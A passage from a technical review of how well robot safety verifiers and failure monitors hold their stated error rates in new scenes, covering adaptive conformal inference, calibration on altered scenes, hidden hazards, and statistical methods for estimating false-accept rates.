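Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the new scene. It adjusts a working error rate $\alpha_t$ after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target, $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a more cautious threshold. With a target of 0.2 and a $\lambda$ of 0.05, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01, so the setting is stable only when one step in five is an error.

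Over $T$ steps, the share of errors differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

With a starting $\alpha_1$ of 0.2, the bound is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 34 points after 50. It holds for any sequence of scenes, even one chosen to cause errors. But it covers only the long-run average, so a robot could make most of its errors in the first minute in each new room.

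This works well for forecasts, because the true value arrives a moment later whatever the forecast was. A safety verifier gets much worse feedback. When the robot refuses an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so a justified refusal looks the same as a needless one. Nobody can calculate the false-accept rate either, because its denominator is the number of unsafe proposals, which can't be counted. When the robot accepts an unsafe action, the resulting harm reveals the mistake.

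Developers could count every refusal as "no error" and control accepted unsafe actions as a share of all decisions. But the rule loosens the threshold whenever no error occurs. With a target of 0.1%, it would keep loosening the threshold until about one decision in a thousand accepted an unsafe action, unless the robot proposed too few unsafe actions to reach that rate.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, avoid learning from harm by letting the learned model mark its own work. Their system, ACoFi, has a network that estimates how safe the robot will remain after an action. With the sign reversed so that higher means more dangerous, it works like this:

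1. Record the score $s_t$ of the action the robot executes.
2. After the next camera image arrives, compute a revised score $r_t$ for the same action.
3. Record how far the first score understated the danger, $\max\{r_t-s_t,0\}$.
4. Take the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of all such shortfalls so far, and lower the threshold by that amount.
5. If the next proposed action scores above the lowered threshold, hand control to a learned backup policy.

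An error means that the latest shortfall exceeded the allowance. Every executed action, including the backup's, provides feedback, even if nothing breaks. But the revised score comes from the same network, so if the network treats a glass table as empty space, both scores will be low and ACoFi will record no error. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned value correspond to real changes in safety, and they don't certify the backup policy.

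They also wrongly conclude that the target error rate applies to the steps on which the robot follows its ordinary policy. The theorem limits errors as a share of all steps, including those under the backup. In one test with a 10% target, the backup was in control for 463 of 1,000 steps. If all 100 permitted errors fell in the other 537 steps, the error rate there would be 18.6%. Singh and colleagues made a similar mistake with BOKBO's denominator.

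The first experiment used a simulated car that moves forward and can only steer, seen from above. During training it drove at constant speed. For the tests, Huriot and colleagues changed its speed by up to 100% at random, its steering by up to one full steering command, or both. They compared ACoFi, at a 20% target, with a fixed threshold that they had chosen for the best balance of safety and progress. These are average steps per run, out of about 605, over 16 runs:

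| Conditions | Low-safety steps, no filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed → ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10 → 22 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18 → 26 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 14 → 22 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18 → 26 |

The car reached its goal five times in every run. ACoFi had fewer low-safety steps throughout, but it used the backup 1.4 to 2.2 times as often, so a stricter fixed threshold might have done as well.

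A second simulation, in which a car had to avoid fixed and movable obstacles, gives a better comparison because both filters used the backup about equally often (435 steps in 1,000 for the fixed threshold and 416 to 463 for ACoFi). Low-safety steps fell from 140 with the fixed threshold to between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on the target. The difficulty arose because the filters led the car into situations its training data didn't represent, not because anyone altered the scene. Both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi.

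In both experiments, "low-safety" means that the network's own value fell below a limit. Huriot and colleagues don't report collisions, so the results show that ACoFi keeps the robot in states the network scores as safe, which is weaker evidence of safety than fewer collisions would be.

### Training and calibrating on altered scenes

Developers can also try to include new scenes in the calibration set before the robot meets them. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST* for the SAFE monitor of Gu and colleagues, which reads a VLA policy's internal features and sets its threshold from successful runs. They added distracting objects to the scene, reworded the instructions, and reran the policy. On a real Franka arm, they also changed backgrounds and object arrangements. They used the new runs to train the monitor, calibrate it, or both.

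The simulated tests used 2,406 runs per policy from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions. The real tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught. Rajaprakash and colleagues averaged it over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%:

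| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered scenes in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Altered scenes in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Altered scenes in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Most of the gain came from training. Changing only the calibration runs, the part that affects the threshold, raised F1 by at most 0.04. For π0 on the real arm, every monitor did worse than one that always predicts failure.

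Calibrating on runs from altered scenes can make a monitor less sensitive. For π0 on a real robot, at a 10% false-alarm target, using altered scenes in training raised F1 from 0.17 to 0.45, but also using them in calibration lowered it to 0.30. Successful runs in cluttered scenes probably score higher than those in clean ones, so including them raises the threshold.

Rajaprakash and colleagues emphasise a second measure, the area under the curve of failures caught against false alarms. It rose in all four settings, though the gain for simulated OpenVLA was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Unlike the usual AUROC, this area covers only the false-alarm rates that the calibrated thresholds reached, so a monitor can increase it by raising more false alarms.

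The monitor generally did worse with a more varied pool of changes, including lighting, table texture and sentence structure, than with distracting objects and simple rewordings alone. Simulated runs helped on the real arm. A monitor trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real scenes had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on the smaller real dataset.

SAFECAST is evidence that altered scenes improve detection, but it reports no comparison of the actual false-alarm rates with the targets, so it doesn't show that a calibrated rate holds in new scenes. It also states that its method doesn't restore a formal guarantee for arbitrary new conditions, which would require the altered scenes to be exchangeable with the real ones.

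### One threshold for false alarms and late detections

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared promised rates with actual ones in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, reads the internal features of a VLA policy and raises an alarm when a score crosses a constant threshold. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn signs that a failure was coming rather than signs that one had already happened. They used Gemini, Google's language model, to mark when each run went wrong in the videos.

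One method uses Learn then Test to find a threshold that satisfies two conditions at once, with 90% confidence. The share of successful runs that trigger an alarm must stay below a limit, and the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm before the failure must stay above a minimum. Failures caught too late count as missed. If no threshold satisfies both conditions, the method returns none.

The experiment covered 14 training and calibration runs with NVIDIA's GR00T policy on LIBERO-X, a set of simulated tasks with increasing changes. Three runs held out individual tasks, three held out new combinations of familiar elements, and eight each held out an entire skill, such as pushing buttons. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successful episodes and 92 to 120 failed ones. For each false-alarm limit, Podolinsky and colleagues chose the highest detection minimum they could certify in at least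 half the runs.

On unseen episodes of familiar tasks, both conditions held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the results were:

| False-alarm limit | Minimum caught in time | Runs certified | False-alarm limit held | Detection minimum held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
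| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

The last two columns are shares of the certified runs. Podolinsky and colleagues write in their abstract that the bounds on both errors held in up to 86% of runs, but 86% is the best result for the false-alarm limit alone. Both bounds can't have held together more often than the one that held less often. They therefore held together in at most 75% of certified runs, or 6 of all 14 runs, at the 25% limit.

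They compare this with two methods that calibrate on successful runs alone and bound only false alarms. One sets a constant threshold from each run's highest score, and the other uses a functional band. Both always return a threshold, so their figures are shares of all 14 runs:

| False-alarm limit | Limit held, constant threshold | Limit held, functional band |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 14% | 29% |
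| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

According to the abstract, these baselines achieved at most 21%, but the functional band reached 29% at the 15% limit. Both did better still at the 10% limit, where VLA-TuG certified nothing.

VLA-TuG's limits held more often mainly because its thresholds kept false alarms further below the limit on familiar tasks. At the 30% limit, its false-alarm rate was only 15% on familiar tasks, so it could rise to 25% on unseen ones without exceeding the limit. At the 50% limit, the rate rose from 31% to 59%, and the limit was usually exceeded. The extra condition made the stated limit more reliable but did not make the monitor better at detecting failures. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG with a 30% limit had almost the same error rates as the constant threshold with a 15% limit. Both raised alarms in about 25% of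 successful runs and caught about 51% of failures in time, though the averages cover different sets of runs.

No threshold could have prevented the weaker detection. Podolinsky and colleagues also averaged the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates up to 40%, where guessing would give at most 20%. That average fell from 68% on familiar tasks to 39% when a whole skill was new.

The minimums are also very low for safety. At the 15% limit, the certificate allows 85% of failures to pass without a timely alarm, and even at the 50% limit it allows 35%. Bounding both rates does limit how many alarms are false. If failures make up a share $\pi$ of runs, the share of alarms that are correct is at least

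$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha},$$

where $\beta$ is the detection minimum and $\alpha$ the false-alarm limit. With a $\beta$ of 35%, an $\alpha$ of 20% and failures in 58% of runs, as in their data, that is 71%. For a robot that fails in 5% of runs, it is 8%.

The 14 runs cover only ten different sets of unseen tasks, because the first two groups of three runs used one set per group. On a real arm, each run had only 12 to 14 successful episodes for calibration. Even with no false alarms in 14 successes, the statistical test could not support a false-alarm limit below about 35%, so this analysis excludes the real robot. A method that returns no threshold when there is too little evidence is more useful here than one that always returns a threshold, although it can detect only a shortage of evidence from familiar tasks, not a future shift.

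### Hazards the camera doesn't reveal

All of these methods depend on the danger leaving some trace in the robot's observations. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the danger leaves no such trace. A Franka arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one safety filter on colour images and another on colour and thermal images. In 20 trials, the arm always lifted the pan in time with the filter trained with thermal images, but failed in 85% with the filter trained on colour images alone.

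In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera can't show whether the bottle contains rice until some spills out. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action chunks that caused a spill. The model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper did so for only one.

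To find such blind spots before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes:

$$\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the label "safe" or "unsafe" is beforehand, and $H(Y\mid X)$ measures how uncertain it still is after the observation $X$. For the wax, it was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for thermal ones. Ordinary accuracy made the colour camera look far better, at 87%. For rice already spilled, the colour camera scored 0.96, so the measure needs a companion test of how well the model predicts failures that haven't happened yet.

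Hidden hazards make shifts harder to notice, because the danger can change while the images stay the same. Suppose a kitchen has equal numbers of blue and white bottles, and only pours from full bottles are unsafe. In the calibration data, half the bottles of each colour are full. The verifier accepts 4% of unsafe pours from blue bottles and none from white ones, so its false-accept rate is 2%. The next kitchen looks the same, but all the blue bottles are full and all the white ones are empty. A novelty detector finds nothing unusual and every estimated importance weight is 1, but the false-accept rate rises to 4% because every unsafe pour now comes from a blue bottle.

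For the wax, Kim and colleagues report that training with thermal data improved safety even when the robot ran on colour images alone. For the rice, they instead adjusted the controller's caution according to how well the model predicted spills, which made the robot more conservative. Training with thermal data can help the model notice faint visual signs, such as wax beginning to melt, but it can't add information that the image doesn't contain. Mootz and colleagues prove more generally that a separate safety encoder can recover information the world model discarded, but not information missing from the observation.

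### Shifts the remedies have survived

The evidence differs a lot between the methods, and no experiment held a false-accept rate to a few percent in new scenes:

| Remedy | Shifts tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | None in the robot studies above | Valid in theory for a new mix of known hazards |
| Threshold for a stated shift | None in the robot studies above | Valid in theory up to the stated limit |
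| Adaptive threshold (Huriot and colleagues) | Random speed and steering, and states missing from the training data, in simulation | Fewer states that the network rates as unsafe; collisions not reported |
| Altered scenes (Rajaprakash and colleagues) | Clutter, lighting, rewordings, new objects and new tasks | Better detection, mostly from training; promised rates not checked |
| Joint limits (Podolinsky and colleagues) | New tasks, combinations and skills in simulation | False-alarm limit held in 40–86% of certified runs, detection minimum in 57–90% |
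| Additional sensor (Kim and colleagues) | Hidden heat and hidden contents, on a real arm, without a change of scene | Burns prevented in 20 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 |

A threshold can hold under a mild shift even when nothing is done to account for it, as BOKBO's median results with different objects and tasks showed. VLA-TuG's limits also held when scores changed by less than the margin left by a cautious threshold.

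For a robot about to enter a new kitchen, it is better to start by training the verifier on altered scenes and adding a sensor, because these improve its scores. A stricter threshold can then compensate for some of the remaining shift. But a developer who wants to claim a 2% false-accept rate for that kitchen still needs examples of unsafe actions that are representative of it.

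## Estimating the false-accept rate in new scenes

Ordinary operation in a new kitchen doesn't reveal the false-accept rate there, because nobody sees what the refused actions would have done. Suppose a robot executes 5,000 actions in the kitchen, four of them break something, and the verifier refuses another 600. If 396 of the refused actions would also have done harm, the verifier accepted 4 of 400 harmful actions, a false-accept rate of 1%. If only 16 would have, it accepted 4 of 20, a rate of 20%. Finding out by experiment would mean letting the robot carry out the 600 actions that scored as most dangerous.

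The verifier can score an action that the robot never runs, so developers can label such actions in other ways. A person can see that a planned path goes through a wine glass. Developers can also stage the hazard with a foam hand or a plastic glass and run the arm slowly, or replay the action in a simulator. Each substitute adds errors. The verifier may score an action near a foam hand differently from the same action near a real one, and a person may misjudge whether a bump would topple the glass.

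Tests on real robots often include only a few labelled failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 8 of 11 failures in a stove task on a real arm. The 95% exact binomial interval for its miss rate is 6% to 61%, which is the range of true rates compatible with that count. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 15 of 18 failures caught while a real robot packed reels, and the same interval there is 4% to 41%. Both intervals treat the failures as independent.

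### Labelled trials in held-out scenes

The most direct method is to test the verifier on labelled unsafe actions from scenes that played no part in training or calibration:

1. List the scenes the robot may enter, such as the homes on a customer list, and draw test scenes from the list at random.
2. Hold out whole families of scenes. If any image of a kitchen is in the training data, keep that kitchen out of the test.
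3. Collect or stage unsafe actions in each scene, and label them without looking at the scores.
4. Score the actions, apply a threshold that was fixed beforehand, and count how many the verifier accepts.
5. Compute an interval that allows for the grouping of actions into scenes.

The result holds for scenes drawn in the same way as the test scenes. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, treats repeated trials in one environment as a degenerate case because they sample no variation between environments. Testing two thousand unsafe actions in one kitchen would give a precise estimate of the false-accept rate there, but would not show how much the rate varies between kitchens.

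Step 5 matters more than it may seem, because errors can cluster within a kitchen just as they do within a run. The within-scene correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly they cluster. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the verifier accepts either all the unsafe actions in a scene or none. With $m$ actions per scene, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the design effect,

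$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Survey statisticians developed this correction for samples of households and villages, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) applies it to classifiers. Suppose a developer tests 2,000 unsafe actions from 12 scenes, about 167 per scene, with a within-scene correlation of 0.3. The design effect is about 51, so the actions carry about as much information as 39 independent ones (2,000/51). If the verifier accepts none of them, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the false-accept rate is below about 7.4%. Treating all 2,000 actions as independent would give an upper bound of 0.15%.

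The figure of 39 is an approximation, because a single correlation doesn't fully describe how errors cluster. These are the upper limits after zero accepts under different assumptions:

| Assumption about the 2,000 actions | Upper limit on the false-accept rate |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.15% |
| Correlation 0.3, with scene rates following a smooth (beta) distribution | 2.4% |
| Correlation 0.3, counted as 39 independent actions | 7.4% |
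| Correlation 0.3, with one shared error rate in some scenes and no errors in the rest | 7.8% |
| No assumption about the correlation | 22% |

The last row treats each scene as a single test, giving 12 successes out of 12. Its limit is the only one in the table that needs no assumption about how errors cluster, except that scenes are independent.

Developers also can't estimate the correlation from a test with no false accepts, since there are no errors to correlate. They could estimate it at a looser threshold, where the verifier makes some mistakes, and assume that it stays about the same. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole scenes many times and recomputes the rate, also fails when there are no errors, because every resample contains none and the interval has zero width. It works when errors occur in many clusters. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots recover from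 mistakes, uses 10,000 resamples over 183 clusters of test runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, warns that cluster-based estimates can be unreliable when there are few runs.

Testing effort is better used on adding scenes than on adding actions to the same 12 scenes. With 20,000 actions in those 12 scenes, the effective number of independent actions rises only from 39 to 40, which is the upper limit (12/0.3). With ten unsafe actions from each of 56 scenes, the design effect is 3.7, so the 560 actions are equivalent to about 151 independent ones. That is enough to support a claim of "under 2%" if the verifier accepts none of them.

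### Simulation corrected by paired trials

Fifty-six kitchens are still a lot to visit, and a simulator can produce thousands of unsafe actions overnight. The trouble is that the verifier may behave differently on simulated images. Prediction-powered inference keeps the large simulated sample and uses a smaller set of real trials to correct its bias:

1. Draw a large set of unsafe actions in scenes typical of those the robot will enter, and build each one in the simulator.
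2. Pick a random subset and stage those actions safely in reality as well.
3. Record whether the verifier accepts the simulated version ($f=1$ if so, otherwise 0) and, for the subset, the real one ($y=1$ if so, otherwise 0).
4. Add the average difference within the pairs to the simulated rate.

With $N$ simulated actions and $n$ separate pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i).$$

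Suppose the verifier accepts 3% of 5,000 simulated unsafe actions. On another 200 unsafe actions, each with a simulated and a real version, it accepts 2.5% of the simulated versions and 5.5% of the real ones. The simulation underestimates the false-accept rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3% + 3%, or 6%.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the pairs. The verifier decides differently in ten of them, accepting only the real version in eight and only the simulated version in two. The differences therefore have a variance of $10/200-0.03^2$, or 0.0491, and their average has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0491/200}$, or 1.57 percentage points. The 5,000 simulated actions have a standard error of only 0.24 points, so the combined standard error is 1.59 points. The 95% interval is 6% plus or minus about 3 points.

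The 200 real trials alone would have given an estimate of 5.5%, plus or minus 3.2 points. Adding 5,000 simulations reduced that margin only to 3.1 points, because the simulated and real decisions have a correlation of only 0.38. The simulations would be more useful if the verifier made its mistakes on the same actions in simulation and in reality. If the simulated and real decisions had disagreed only six times, all in the same direction, the margin would have been 2.4 points.

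Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on real robots. Their system, SureSim, estimates a policy's average score at picking up and placing objects. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a single photograph, and added up to about 2,100 objects that existed only in simulation. They used the same random seed for the policy in both versions and averaged each simulated result over slightly different starting positions, so that chance differences would not hide a real correlation. With 60 pairs, the savings were:

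| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between simulation and reality | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | None |

For the diffusion policy, simulation reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160, on a scale where 1 is complete success. That is useful for comparing policies, but an interval that wide can't establish a 2% false-accept rate. For π0 with four positions, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulations, because more simulation doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the correction.

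This limit is especially strict for rare errors. If the verifier had made the same decision in all 200 pairs, the formula would give a correction of zero with no apparent uncertainty. But the true share of disagreements could still be as high as 1.5%, and all of them could be actions that the verifier accepts only in reality. Testing the verifier on 200 real unsafe actions, without simulation, and finding no accepts would also give an upper bound of 1.5%. Badithela and colleagues avoid this false certainty by using intervals that remain valid for small samples.

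The formula also assumes there is no disagreement about which actions are unsafe, but a simulated glass may stay upright when the real one would fall. In that case, developers need to correct both the share of all actions that are unsafe and accepted and the share that are unsafe, then divide the first by the second. If the pairs come from only a few kitchens, the interval must also allow for clustering. Wan and colleagues add that developers would have to recompute the correction after retraining the policy.

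### Edited images

Building a new kitchen in a simulator can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, describe a quicker way to predict which changes will make a policy fail. They edit photographs of familiar scenes instead. Their system, RoboART, works as follows:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary runs, and have an image generator make one change, such as blue lighting or a person beside the table.
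2. Have a vision-language model choose the best of four versions, or discard them all if none matches the instruction.
3. Measure how far each edited image lies from ordinary images in the policy's internal features.
4. Count an image as anomalous if the distance exceeds a threshold. Set the threshold so that the anomaly rate on ordinary images equals the policy's usual failure rate, about 35%.
5. Predict that the policy will fail as often as the edited images are anomalous.

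Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 real trials of two policies under 12 changes. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, but they ranked the changes well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. For one policy, RoboART correctly predicted that a different table height would lower the success rate far more than a person standing nearby. The real success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% when the table height changed and hardly changed when a person stood nearby.

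These are errors in predicting task success, and they are much larger than a 2% false-accept rate. The assumption that unfamiliar images lead to failure also doesn't suit a verifier, which can reject everything unfamiliar and have no false accepts.

Developers could instead give the verifier the same unsafe action with the original image and with the edited one. An action that would knock over a glass on a white table would also do so on a blue one, so the old label still applies. The share of unsafe actions whose scores drop below the threshold after the edit estimates how many new false accepts the change would cause. But if the edit adds a person or moves an object, a safe action may become unsafe, so someone has to relabel it.

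The estimate also depends on realistic editing. Majumdar and colleagues note that changing the light did not change the shadows, and that an added object's shape could differ between the overhead and wrist camera images. Edited images can't represent invisible changes, such as a heavier bottle. A developer can check the edits by physically recreating some of them and applying the paired correction described above.

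### Rollouts in video models

An edited image shows only one moment, but a world model that generates video can show what happens next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin et al., 2025) adapts Google's Veo 2 video model to predict four camera views from a starting image and a series of robot poses. A policy controls the simulated robot for eight seconds, and people judge the resulting video.

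The system's predictions were compared with over 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five two-armed tasks. The predictions ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates in the videos were lower than the real ones. Tests of one policy also changed the background, added small or large distracting objects, or replaced the object to be moved. Predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86.

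Choromanski and colleagues then looked for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes containing a hazard. When told to grab a red block quickly, the policy touched a person's hand in the video. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The policy did both again when the team staged the scenes with real props. This is good evidence that a video model can find hazards worth testing, but a few chosen examples don't show how often the policy behaves unsafely, and the test involved no action verifier.

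Video models differ in the direction of their errors:

- *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both the models it compared made tasks look easier than they were.
- In *DreamTrue* (2026), an existing model often showed failed grasps as completed tasks. The straight line fitted to its results implies that a policy with no real successes would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. A retrained model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

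A high correlation can hide such errors. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses this kind of correlation as its main measure of a world model. But a model that halved every success rate would have a correlation of exactly 1. To estimate a false-accept rate, developers also need the size of the error. *PiL-World* (2026) starts each real run and its imagined counterpart from the same observation, which produces the kind of pairs a correction requires.

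Optimistic models are particularly dangerous as a source of labels. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot motions and replayed them to see which failed. They counted a value above one half as a prediction of success. By that measure, a world model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted success for 80% of 484 failed simulated motions. Training it on such failures reduced this to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. On a real arm, a video model's prediction looked more like success than failure in 27 of 30 failed runs, and in 10 or 12 of 30 after similar training. Some of the improvement in simulation came from the model becoming more pessimistic overall, because the share of successful motions with a value of one half or less rose from 31% to 38% in the main comparison.

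Suppose a policy proposes 100 unsafe actions and the verifier accepts 10 of them. If a world model detects only the 20 most obvious hazards, and the verifier rejects all of those, the estimated false-accept rate is zero instead of 10%. The estimate leaves out the subtle hazards, which are probably the ones the verifier also misses.

Generated video can affect the verifier's score too. Wan and colleagues cite GE-Sim 2.0, whose developers ran the same verifier on generated and recorded video of the same tasks. Its accuracy differed by eight percentage points, which they attribute to visual flaws in the generated video. A developer who estimates a false-accept rate from generated scenes should therefore compare both the labels and the scores with those from real scenes.

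### Testing rare hazards more often

Developers can stage a rare hazard more often than it occurs, as they can for calibration, and then give each group of unsafe actions its natural weight. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of unsafe actions in the new scenes, and the verifier accepts $a_g$ of the $n_g$ that the developers test, the estimated false-accept rate is

$$\hat r=\sum_g \pi_g\,\frac{a_g}{n_g}.$$

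Suppose 95% of unsafe actions are collisions and 5% are spills of hot liquid, and the verifier accepts 1% of the collisions and 20% of the spills. The true overall rate is 1.95%. A developer who tests 200 of each should find about 2 accepted collisions and 40 accepted spills. Dividing 42 by 400 would give 10.5%, but the weighted formula gives 1.95%.

How much this helps depends on how the developer divides the 400 tests:

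| Collisions and spills tested | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error of the spill rate |
|---|---|---|
| 380 and 20 (random sampling) | 0.69 points | 8.9 points |
| 330 and 70 | 0.57 points | 4.8 points |
| 200 and 200 | 0.68 points | 2.8 points |

Testing equal numbers of spills and collisions greatly improves the spill estimate but barely improves the overall estimate, because it leaves fewer tests for collisions, which make up most of the total. A moderate increase in spill tests improves both estimates.

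The weights are an assumption about the new scenes. If spills are 15% of unsafe actions there, the overall rate is 3.85%, twice the estimate. Reporting the rate for each group lets readers redo the calculation with other weights. *RoboRecover* similarly gives two averages over its nine groups of robot mistakes, one weighted by the groups' frequencies in its test set and one that weights them all equally.

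Testing a group only a few times can also leave a large error undetected. Suppose a group makes up 30% of unsafe actions and the verifier accepts none of the ten that the developer tests. The group adds zero to the estimate, but its true false-accept rate could be as high as 26%, which would add almost 8 percentage points to the overall rate.

Importance sampling extends the idea to continuous conditions, such as the distance between a cup and the table's edge. The developer samples dangerous distances more often and weights each result by how common that distance is in practice. Badithela and colleagues mention earlier work that used it in simulation to assess the safety of a self-driving system. They caution that the real distribution of environments is hard to model in a simulator, which can bias the guarantee. None of the verifier studies described earlier used importance sampling to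 estimate a false-accept rate in new scenes.

### Estimates without labels

Several methods try to avoid labelling altogether. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a classifier's overall error rate:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled examples from familiar conditions.
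2. Find the confidence level that leaves exactly that share of the examples below it.
3. In the new conditions, count the share of unlabelled examples below the same level, and use it as the estimated error rate.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a verifier's error rate in a new room from the share of actions whose confidence falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is chosen so that the share of familiar actions below it equals the verifier's error rate on those actions. If the verifier is wrong about 3% of familiar actions, and 3% of them have a confidence below 0.7, the cutoff is 0.7. If 8% of actions in the new room fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate there is 8%. On standard image and text datasets, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

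For an action verifier, 8% would be the combined rate of false accepts and false refusals, which ATC doesn't separate. ATC also assumes that low confidence is as good a guide to mistakes in new scenes as it was before. If a verifier confidently treats a glass table as empty space, its confidence will stay above the level ATC uses, and ATC won't count the mistake.

The problem is not limited to ATC. Suppose a verifier refuses 100 of 1,000 unlabelled actions and accepts the other 900. Even if all 100 refused actions were unsafe, the false-accept rate could be zero, if none of the accepted actions is unsafe, or 47%, if 90 of them are (90 of 190 unsafe actions). The images, actions and scores are identical in both cases, so the rate cannot be calculated from them alone. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled distribution and the new unlabelled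 one, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new distribution can be determined only if assumptions about the shift also determine the new labels' probabilities.

Reasonable assumptions can lead to quite different answers. In the invented familiar scenes from the first section, the verifier refused 2,390 of 10,000 actions, including 490 unsafe ones, and accepted 10 unsafe ones. In the new scene, it refused 3,300 of 10,000. Without labels, that count is compatible with all of these:

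| Assumption about the new scene | Unsafe actions accepted | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted or refused action is as likely to be unsafe as before | 9 | 1.3% |
| The verifier accepts the same share of unsafe actions, and of safe ones, as before | 33 | 2% |
| None (the invented scene's true labels) | 300 | 15% |

The assumption in the middle row fixes the false-accept rate at its old value of 2%, so it can't be used to test whether the rate has changed. The assumption in the top row lets the rate change, but only because the verifier refuses more actions. That assumption rules out new kinds of hazard that the verifier accepts more often.

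Comparing models has the same weakness. A developer could train two verifiers from different random starting points and count how often they disagree. If they disagree on 6% of actions, exactly one is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 3%. But if neither training set contained a glass table, both verifiers may accept the same 90 unsafe actions, and the disagreement rate would not include those errors. The agreement rate equals accuracy only under further assumptions. Garg and colleagues note that some label-free methods require the models to be calibrated in the new conditions, which is rarely true of networks calibrated only on the old ones.

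These signals are still useful for deciding where to collect labels, and a modest number of labels can greatly narrow the range of possible false-accept rates. If a person checks a random 149 of the 900 accepted actions and finds none unsafe, the 900 probably include fewer than about 18 unsafe ones. If the 100 refused actions were all unsafe, the false-accept rate is then below about 15%, rather than possibly as high as 47%.

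### Searching for false accepts

A random sample may miss a rare mistake that a search can find quickly. The developer starts with actions known to be unsafe and changes the scene or the motion in ways that keep them unsafe. A program keeps the variants with the lowest scores, changes those again, and repeats. Someone then confirms that each accepted variant is unsafe, preferably with a simulator or rule that the search did not use.

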